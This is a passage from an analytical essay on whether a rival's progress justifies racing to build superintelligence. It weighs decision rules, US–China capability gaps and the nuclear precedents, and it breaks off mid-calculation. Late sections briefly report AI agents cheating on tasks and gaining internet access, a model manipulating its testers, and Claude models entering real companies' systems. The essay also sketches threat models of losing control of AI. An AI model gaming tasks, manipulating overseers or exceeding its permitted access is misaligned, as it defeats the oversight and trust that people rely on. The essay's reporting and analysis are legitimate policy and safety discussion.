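Suppose the developer, weighing both dangers, must choose between building now and holding back for a year. Building now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe whatever the rival does. Holding back carries a 50% risk if the rival builds and a 10% risk if it doesn't.

| | Rival builds | Rival stays out | Worst risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |
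| Hold back | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20 points |

The first rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose maximum risk is lowest. Building carries a risk of at most 30%, and holding back a risk of up to 50%, so this rule favours building.

The second rule, minimax regret, measures how much worse each option does than the best choice in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Holding back adds 20 points of risk if the rival builds, and building adds 20 points if the rival stays out, so the options tie. Small changes in the estimates would break the tie. If the rival's risk were 55%, the rule would favour building, and if a year of research cut the developer's own risk to 5%, it would favour holding back.

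The third rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected risk. That choice depends on how likely the rival is to build. As in the earlier calculation, the options have equal expected risk when that probability is 50%.

Supporters of the precautionary principle disagree about which decision rule expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or fail, and in any case would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst result, a dead lake and harmed animals, can happen only if the chemical is added. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved is the larger mistake. Hansson thinks maximin is the cautious rule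 here, while others defend minimax regret. Steel replies that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

In the superintelligence table, the rules differ more in their implied assumptions about the rival than in how they treat danger. Maximin gives the same answer as treating the rival as certain to build. With two options and two possibilities, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the possibilities as equally likely. So a developer that says it is going by the worst case because nobody can know what the rival will do is in effect deciding as if it knew the rival would build.

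Applying a worst-case rule to risks is also odd. The developer has estimated the chance that an unprecedented machine causes a catastrophe, but refuses to estimate the chance that a competitor trains such a machine this year, which seems, if anything, easier. If the developer uses no probabilities at all, it has to rank outcomes instead. Catastrophe is then possible in every cell of the table, so the worst case is the same whether the developer builds or holds back, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

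The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would not apply maximin here. He uses it only under conditions drawn from John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the threats are credible, and the cautious option guarantees a result that people could accept and wouldn't much care to improve on. Buying insurance often meets these conditions, but neither building superintelligence nor holding back guarantees such a result.

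Someone could still get a verdict from maximin by ranking the catastrophes. If life under a hostile government's superintelligence would be worse than extinction, and going first would prevent it, then only holding back risks the worst outcome, and maximin favours building. If extinction is worse, both options can lead to it, and maximin again favours neither. The case for acting would then depend on the judgement that living under such a government is worse than extinction, which many people would reject and few people who talk about the race state openly.

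### Can any version of the principle recommend building?

Steel thinks the precautionary principle can survive Sunstein's objection if precautions are proportionate to the threat, and he breaks proportionality into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution doesn't also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing, from the precautions that pass, the one with the smallest downsides. Each version of the principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what to do about it.

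The version "if something could possibly cause a global catastrophe, don't do it" rules out building superintelligence. But holding back could possibly cause a catastrophe too, through the rival's system, so the same rule forbids it and it fails the consistency requirement as a precaution against our own system. Building fails as a precaution against the rival's system for the same reason. Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle is therefore right about versions like this one.

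A stricter version might rule out only options with a risk above 40%. Building, at 30%, would be allowed. If the chance that the rival builds is more than 75%, holding back has an overall risk above 40%, and the principle consistently recommends building instead. The argument for acting can therefore be coherent, but it needs a confident forecast about the rival and a reason for setting the limit at 40% rather than 20%, which would rule out building too. A developer that chose 40% because it falls between the two risks would only be restating its preference. Steel suggests that some actions may fail under every version, and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example.

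The requirement also applies to people who want to stop. They can't defend a unilateral halt without considering the rival. Steel rejects a similar omission in a medical case, where a doctor calls antibiotics before surgery "precautionary" by considering infection but ignoring the spread of resistant bacteria. The decision should take into account any plausible and serious side effect, whichever side's case it weakens.

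Consistency is still hard to apply when the harms are of different kinds. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* complains that Steel calls the effects of climate change catastrophic, but not the cost of a carbon tax, without explaining how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Comparing the loss of control of an AI with the loss of a country's freedom to another state is at least as hard, and a developer can make either restraint or development pass the consistency test by choosing which loss to call catastrophic.

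### The same standard of evidence for the rival

Another reply to the case for building is that the rival may be only a conjecture. If a vague possibility were enough, anyone could justify any weapon by imagining an enemy about to build it. The bioethicist David Resnik limits precaution to threats that are both serious and plausible. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedents or a fit with what people already know. A fair rule would apply the same standard to the danger from the rival and the danger from one's own AI.

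The danger from our own system and the danger from a rival's share part of their evidence. If alignment methods are unreliable in our laboratory, they are probably unreliable in the rival's, unless the rival knows something we don't. So a developer that takes its own misbehaving agents seriously doesn't need separate proof that a rival's system could go wrong. It still needs evidence for the rest of the rival premise, which is that the rival is able and willing to build such a system before any halt could end or spread, and that the rival would run a larger risk by going first than we would.

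The same standard of evidence applies to both camps. People who would halt development because of dangers not yet seen at full scale can't fairly demand direct proof of a rival's programme. People also can't dismiss loss of control as science fiction and then rely on a rival's secret programme for which they have even less evidence.

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", a form of caution that gives extra weight to bad forecasts. This works when only one option has a frightening forecast. Here, the forecasts for building superintelligence and for holding back while a rival builds it are both frightening, so giving extra weight to each doesn't help the developer choose.

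### Options the table leaves out

The choice between building superintelligence and holding back leaves out other options, including negotiating, preparing defences and slowing the rival down. Sunstein's coal example also leaves out an option. He concedes in a footnote that a country could cut back on both coal and nuclear power and use solar power instead, if it could afford to.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that a single company could try. The company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The developer in the earlier example had a similar option when it watched the rival and, half the time, managed to restart and build first. The risk under that option was 35% if the rival built and 10% if it didn't. If we add the option to the table as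 a third row, minimax regret favours it, because its largest regret is 5 points, compared with 20 for each of the others. Expected risk still favours it over building unless the rival is more than 80% likely to build. Maximin still favours building, but by 5 points instead of 20.

If defences or an agreement brought that 35% below 30%, the third option would beat building in both columns, and all three rules would favour it. A defence could therefore change the answer by making the wait for a rival's superintelligence less dangerous than rushing to build our own, even if it didn't make the rival's system harmless.

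A conditional pause is hard to carry out. Irving himself warns that it commits a company to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies seldom do. The pause could also end too late if a rival hides its training runs.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the US government pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race would the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. Lifland accepts much of the rival premise, since he plans for the possibility that China will race regardless. But he doesn't conclude that the United States should build as fast as possible now, because he thinks making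 the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is much too short for that even if it won the race.

These other options have drawbacks. Talks can waste a lead, and attempts to slow a rival can provoke it. Under Steel's efficiency requirement, however, a developer should prefer a precaution with smaller drawbacks if it can be consistently recommended. The developer therefore has to compare building with these options as well as with doing nothing.

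### Is the preference for inaction a bias?

People favour what they already have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with very reliable service and the other with cheaper, less reliable service. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the first group chose the one they had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's. The second group favoured its own combination in almost the same proportions. It is unlikely that so many customers already had the service that suited them best.

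Their reversal test is a way to catch this bias. When someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, one considers lowering it instead. If that would be bad too, the person needs to explain why the present level is best. Their main example is a safe treatment to raise human intelligence. People who object to it seldom want everyone to become slightly less intelligent.

People who want a halt to AI development pass this test, because they think going faster would be bad and going slower would be good. Their view may be wrong in other ways, but they aren't attached to the present speed. People who oppose both a pause and a crash programme need to explain why they favour today's pace.

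The test is more awkward for someone who wants AI to stay exactly as capable as it is now. But Bostrom and Ord accept that a person can meet it by showing that there is little to gain from a change and a great deal to lose. They also say that the test is less conclusive when the change is very large. Empowering a superintelligence is a very large change and, by definition, hard to undo. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

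Their second test fits the rival premise better. Suppose a poison in the water threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and people take a permanent treatment to cancel its effect. Years later the poison disappears. If nobody would then want to undo the treatment, that is a strong reason to think the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of its defences because a rival has done so, and the rival later puts its own generals back in charge. Many people would want the first country to do the same. This case is more like Bostrom and Ord's example of growth hormone taken to prevent a fall in average height than their intelligence treatment, because people might well stop taking the hormone once the cause of the fall had gone. So someone can support building superintelligence when a rival is building it and oppose building it otherwise,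 and neither view need be a bias. But the country may be unable to take back control of its defences as easily as people can stop taking a hormone, or at all.

Bias is a better explanation when someone accepts every premise about the rival and still prefers to hold back simply because it is inaction. If the rival is certain to build, that person is accepting a 50% risk to avoid causing a 30% one. Psychologists call this omission bias, although there may be moral reasons to treat harm we cause differently from harm we allow.

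Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, gives a reason for stopping that doesn't depend on any such preference. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that people who stopped developing it would be very unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the opposite worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you can never get warm again. This is a strong answer to people who fear a permanent ban, but a weaker one to the rival premise, because the danger remains when only one developer stops.

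Under the rival premise, therefore, a company can't show that it was careful merely by pointing out that it built nothing. But by Sunstein's argument, the strong precautionary principle forbids building as firmly as waiting. A developer that rejects the principle because it rules out waiting still needs a separate reason to build.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that one needs "a damn good reason" to keep building a thing that might kill everyone. A dangerous rival could be such a reason, but the developer should have to show that it is. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong precautionary principle in roughly this way, as a rule about who must produce the evidence, and denies that it demands eliminating all risk or ignores trade-offs. A practical reason to put the burden on the developer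 is that one that has held back for a month can usually start again, while one that has empowered a superintelligence may not be able to stop. That reason is much weaker if the rival will finish in three weeks.

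## Whether a rival would get there anyway

A developer has plenty of time to wait if its rival is five years behind, but almost none if the rival is three weeks behind. Premise (2), that a rival will build and empower superintelligence first if we hold back, is therefore partly a claim about how far behind the rival is. Most attempts to measure this gap compare the United States with China, because no other country has companies competing seriously at the frontier, the level of the best existing models.

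### How far behind Chinese companies are

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined a model called DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its evaluators treat AI models like students who have sat some of the same exams. Each model has an ability, θ, each question has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

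so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. The evaluators find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and then ask how long ago American models had the ability that the Chinese one has now. DeepSeek V4 came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own figures made DeepSeek V4 look only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and the best American model 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and the American model 78%. A company can train its models on published tests, sometimes without meaning to, since the questions circulate online. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern for models that anyone can download, which include most of the best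 Chinese ones. Downloadable models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a similar method on a wider set of tests. By its index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. By Epoch's index it did not, although the commentary's main point was that America's advantage in chips mattered more than its lead in models.

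The gap seemed to close in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that it was about a month and a half behind on a general index that gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming problems, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's general index. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the best recent models in cyberattack tests.

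All these figures measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A leader thinking of stopping needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is harder because it requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to need until late December to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That is a gap of almost nine months, and the trend for Chinese companies as a whole implied eleven.

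Moonshot may have been faster. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, had scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. The July estimate for Mythos Preview was 161. If the scores are comparable, Moonshot closed the gap in six and a half months, but they may not be, because the index shifts as results come in and the estimate for Mythos Preview had a wide margin of error. The commenter also noted that an American model first passed 162 in April, so the gap measured back from Kimi's release was six months. In November, Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

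Chinese newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of many months. Only three percentage points separated DeepSeek V4 from the best American model in the mathematics contest when CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

Amodei has proposed a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, which fits within the American lead of six to nine months. But Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment work, and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. An extra year or two would exceed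 that lead unless China slowed down too.

### Companies only weeks apart

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. Their next major public models came out a month apart. According to scaling01's figures, Anthropic was improving faster on that index, so the two companies may not stay this close.

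Release dates are also a poor guide to who finished first. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the public heard of it, which is longer than the time between the two companies' releases.

Premise (2) is therefore close to true for a company that stops alone. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would probably reach the same point within weeks and would have no obvious reason to stop there. But if a government stopped all its companies at once, the nearest rival would be half a year or more behind and have far fewer chips.

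Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's real lead is in chips. He puts its advantage in compute, the total supply of AI computing power, at about nine to one; Wang puts it at seven to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in full proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American company's research is about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. He thinks the lead in research is much less secure, because a spy could wipe it out overnight by copying the right files. He also considers that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart.

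### What China seems to want

A country that could build superintelligence may not be trying to. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and the armed forces want it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models and winning on applications such as robots and drones. It argues that leaders who believed in superintelligence would be less relaxed about that gap.

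That is a reasonable inference, but Chinese leaders may accept the gap because they can't close it. Brookings describes companies that are short of both advanced chips and capital and have had to use what they have more cleverly. Company executives may also have different goals from policymakers. Alibaba's chief executive has a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as his company's goal.

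Some Chinese commentators regard the American debate about slowing down as a trick. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected reactions in September for the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies wanted a slowdown because they were finding it harder to stay ahead, and predicted that none would slow down themselves: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should develop AI together and that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper good governance.

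Ma says almost the same thing about American companies that Bessent says about China. Nobody in the article says that China is racing to superintelligence, or that it would slow down if the United States did. An article in the party press is weak evidence of secret plans either way, but it suggests that many Chinese readers would doubt even a real American slowdown.

Chinese aims could also change if the United States stopped. A strategy of following closely works only if someone else is ahead, and leaders who had been content with second place might try for first. When DMMF asked on a forum whether China would really build AGI if Western companies stopped, one person replied that it very likely couldn't in a year and probably could in a century. People who say that China will get there anyway seldom say when, even though a halt that gains fifteen years is worth much more than one that gains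 fifteen months.

### How a leader speeds up its followers

The measured gap is how far a follower trails when it can learn from a leader. Some of what it learns comes from published work. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Leading companies publish less now, but employees still take ideas with them when they change jobs.

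A follower also benefits from knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, without publishing its method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then. DeepSeek's researchers may already have been working on the idea. But once OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked, they could put their limited compute into it with much less fear of wasting it.

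Followers can learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has traced such efforts to Chinese companies, and President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that this might explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. A model trained on another's answers would probably be weak where the other often refuses to answer. The timing also provides some evidence of distillation, since scaling01 finds that Chinese scores on one index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite the shortage of chips. But scaling01 puts little weight on this evidence, and the faster rise could also have happened because catching up is easier than leading or because Chinese companies were training for those tests.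 Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps, and the main accusers are a competitor and a rival government.

Anthropic argues that China stays close because of distillation and smuggled chips, and that stopping both could give the United States a lead of one to two years. If so, much of the Chinese threat comes from American work, which casts doubt on the claim that China would build superintelligence anyway.

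One developer's success also attracts money to its rivals. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within nine months entrepreneurs in China had founded both Moonshot and DeepSeek. They might have done so without ChatGPT, but investors would have needed more persuading. Leading developers have prompted new rivals inside the United States too. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared Google's lead, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough.

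A leader that stops would give rivals no new help of this kind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give this as a reason for the United States to slow down even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar case, which it describes as speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, which would be very useful to know.

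If American companies stopped training new models, Chinese companies could still distill the American models already on sale until they caught up. After that, they would have no more advanced models to copy and would have to do the remaining work toward superintelligence themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that an American company needs two years to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. If the Americans continue, a Chinese company that stays nine months behind them gets there in 33 months. If the Americans all stop, the Chinese company takes nine months to reach today's frontier and, using Parrack's ratio of research speeds, another 46 months to reach superintelligence alone, for a total of 55. The halt delays the Chinese superintelligence by 22 months, but the Chinese company now gets there first.

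The example may understate the delay, since the ratio reflects only chips and leaves out the lost ideas. It may also overstate the delay, because China would have four and a half years to make or smuggle more chips and hire idle American engineers.

### When followers set the pace

Developers who are behind sometimes overtake the leader. Google invented the transformer, and five years later OpenAI used it to build the product that started the current race. Ideas also move between China and the United States in both directions. *America First* points out that American companies now use techniques developed by Chinese researchers.

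The followers have also been catching up recently. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. According to DW, China's lag has shrunk from up to five years to a few months. On the index that put Kimi K3 closest to the American models, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models ahead by late 2027.

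On Epoch AI's index, the same analysis finds no crossing. That index is the better guide to general ability because it accounts for how hard each test is. But we can't tell from either trend how a Chinese company would do in the lead, since none has been there. Copying is easier than leading, and a company that does well with a leader to follow may slow down a great deal without one. It may also prove very good at leading, as OpenAI did. A government planning a long halt would be unwise to count on that slowdown.

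### The German bomb

In two historical cases, a government feared that a rival would get there first, and historians have since learned what the rival was doing.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists. The German army soon started a uranium project.

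By early 1942 the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicists again that year, heard that nothing would be ready for three or four years, and dropped the bomb project by the autumn. The US Army was taking charge of the Manhattan Project at the time. Small, competing German groups kept trying to build a reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got the first reactor running in December 1942. The Germans' last attempt, in a cellar in Haigerloch, had still not worked when Allied troops arrived in April 1945.

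By early 1944, British intelligence officers doubted that Germany had a serious bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger evidence. He did not get it until that November, when an American mission called Alsos seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. In a 1947 book about the mission, he recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

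Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, so he asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. Very few colleagues, if any, left for the same reason. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the most common reason for staying was plain scientific curiosity, and that others wanted to shorten the war with Japan or worried about their careers. The project went on, and its scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

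So the rival premise was false for most of the Manhattan Project, and for at least two years the people in charge couldn't tell. This doesn't show that they were wrong to start, because with a war on and Hitler as the rival, even a modest chance of a German bomb was a strong reason to build one. But the work could continue even if that chance disappeared, because by 1944 the project had more than 100,000 people and other reasons to continue.

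The American bomb project also sped up the next rival, the Soviet Union. Stalin had kept a small atomic programme going since 1943 and ordered an all-out effort two weeks after Hiroshima. By then everyone knew that a bomb would work, an official American report had described which methods of producing fissile material had succeeded, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American one.

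### The hydrogen bomb

That test led to the second case. Some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, discussed the proposal in October 1949, and all eight members present advised against it. Nobody yet had a design that worked, and the members thought the existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with. Six of them said the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

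Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, had helped build these bombs. In his 1976 book *The Advisors*, he asked what would have happened if Truman had listened to the committee. He started from the actual dates:

| Date | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | American "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb, too big to drop from an aircraft | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | American "King", an ordinary fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
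| August 1953 | First Soviet bomb to use fusion, of a more limited design | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | American "Bravo", which led to bombs that aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

In what York called the worst plausible case, American restraint doesn't delay the Soviet tests. The Soviet test of August 1953 alarms Washington, which begins a full programme, and the first true American hydrogen bomb follows within months of the Soviet one in November 1955. As a rough check, Truman's order and the Mike test were 33 months apart, and the same interval from August 1953 ends in May 1956, six months after the Soviet bomb. In the case York thought most probable, the Soviet bomb comes later than 1955, because Soviet physicists don't have American tests to spur them on or to learn from.

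York concluded that the committee had been right and that, even in the worst case, the United States could have waited to see what the Soviet Union did without putting itself in serious danger. The American King bomb was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953 and could destroy almost any city. The United States also had more than a thousand nuclear weapons by then, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

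Later evidence counts against York's most probable case. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues began work in 1948, well before Truman's decision, on the design they tested in 1953. Sakharov also thought that Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did. York's supporters have suggested that Soviet scientists learned how Mike worked from its fallout. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague did collect fresh snow to look for traces, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake. The Americans had still shown that a very large hydrogen bomb could work, which presumably helped somewhat. The worst case now looks more likely than York thought, though his argument was meant to hold even in that case.

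Another objection is that York argues with hindsight. The design that Truman's advisers had in mind in 1949 turned out not to work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in early 1951, and York assumes that Americans would have found it about as quickly after a later start, but with bad luck it might have taken them longer. Political reactions matter too, not only the number of bombs on each side. If the Soviet Union had been first with a weapon of this size, allies might have lost confidence in the United States, and a frightened Congress might have demanded a more reckless programme than the one it got.

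In 1949, Americans also said that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb anyway, and they were right. But York makes a good case that if the United States had held back, it would have spent about six months in second place, at a time when being second was fairly safe.

### Why AI may be different

Coming second was safe because the United States already had another weapon that was good enough. The closest equivalent in AI is probably compute. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. That would help a great deal against a slightly better AI but might not help against a much better one, just as nine amateurs playing as a team will still lose to a chess grandmaster.

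A small lead in AI could also grow, as York's six months could not, because AI already helps to build its successors and a hydrogen bomb does not help to design the next one. If a system made research ten times as fast, the first country to have it would make five years of ordinary progress in six months. Being even slightly behind that country might then be very dangerous.

One difference between AI and the hydrogen bomb favours holding back. Soviet physicists had to rely on spies and on snow samples tested for fallout, but a Chinese company can put millions of questions to an American model and train on the answers. A follower in AI probably depends more on its leader than the Soviet hydrogen-bomb programme did, so a leader that stops would probably deprive its follower of more help.

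York's plan also needed a signal to restart. The United States could tell within days that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb because the explosion shook the ground and put fallout into the air, but a training run in a data centre does neither. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and a government with a reason for secrecy could keep a model secret for much longer, or indefinitely.

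## Whether the rival would be worse

Even if a rival is certain to build superintelligence first, a developer has no reason to hurry unless the rival's system would be more dangerous than the developer's own. This is premise (3), and it covers both a careless rival that loses control of its system and a hostile one that keeps control and uses the system to cause harm.

Amodei made both claims about China in a September 2026 passage that Bauschard quotes. He wrote that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing. He added that if those projects got past the risks, they could still dominate democracies by force, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control in the same essay, yet assumes that China's AI will obey its government.

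### Bad aims matter only if someone is in control

Let c be the chance that a builder keeps control of its superintelligence, and b the chance that a builder in control uses it to do catastrophic harm. Things go well with probability c × (1 − b), so the total risk is

1 − c × (1 − b).

Suppose two builders are equally careful, but one has a 10% chance of misusing a system it controls and the other has a 60% chance. If each has a 90% chance of keeping control, their total risks are 19% and 64%, so it matters a great deal which of them wins. If each has only a 10% chance of keeping control, the risks are 91% and 96%. The gap is smaller because the second builder, though its aims are just as bad, would rarely keep enough control to act on them.

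Someone who believes that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence can't also give Chinese domination as a main reason for hurrying, because domination is the main worry only if control will probably be achievable in the time available.

Authoritarian control of superintelligence could be a permanent disaster. Past dictatorships fell when rulers died, soldiers refused orders, economies failed or foreign armies invaded. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not need soldiers or taxpayers, could watch everybody all the time, and would have no foreign equal to fear. This is speculative, but it is a good reason to regard such a regime as worse than an ordinary tyranny.

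It is uncertain whether a Chinese lead would bring this about. Amodei concedes that the people most likely to suffer from Chinese AI repression are the Chinese, and a government that represses its own citizens does not necessarily want to rule other countries. Bauschard adds that drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as a good model. He would take it very seriously if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that Americans could neither detect nor repair, but he wouldn't worry much if China moved up one place on a leaderboard.

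AI companies and democratic governments, like hostile governments, might misuse an obedient superintelligence. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" (The Daily Beast, *AI boss sounds alarm on the dangers of artificial intelligence*). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also wanted laws to stop democratic governments from abusing powerful AI, and "guardrails for everyone". A developer comparing itself with a rival should therefore give its own b a value above zero.

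### Whether the builder makes any difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence. They argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone dies. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the institute's reasoning. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of its own, present methods would very likely give it the wrong ones, and an AI so much more capable than people would be lethal if its goals were wrong. A careful company trains its AI by much the same methods as a careless one, so on this view its care would not prevent that outcome.

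A year after the book, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) reviewed what had happened since in a post with the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post describes swarms of OpenAI agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and get internet access. It also describes a model from Anthropic, the company best known for caution, that manipulated people while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

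If every builder is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, the prospect of a rival is no reason to go first. Suppose that likelihood is 95%. Going first then carries a 95% risk, while never building carries a risk of 95% multiplied by the chance that someone else builds. Going first is therefore riskier unless someone else is certain to build, in which case the risks are equal.

In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

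Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, traces the disagreement to how hard the problems are. If they are hard but within reach of Anthropic's methods, then competence and real concern about safety are most of what we need, and Anthropic looks good. If they are well beyond those methods, things look grim whichever developer is in front. A careful developer is therefore much safer than a careless one in the first case, but not in the second.

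Care matters with present systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet, a mistake that someone checking the set-up could have caught. It is much harder to say whether such checks would still help with a system more intelligent than the people doing the checking. Evidence from 2026 can't settle that, and most of the argument about who should build superintelligence depends on it.

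### How much worse the rival has to be

If care does matter, going first is the safer choice only when the rival would be worse by at least a certain amount, and that amount is larger than people tend to assume.

Go back to the developer whose system carries a 30% risk now and 10% after a year's research. Its rival has a 40% chance of arriving during that year, and the rival's system carries a risk of R. If the developer waits, the total risk is

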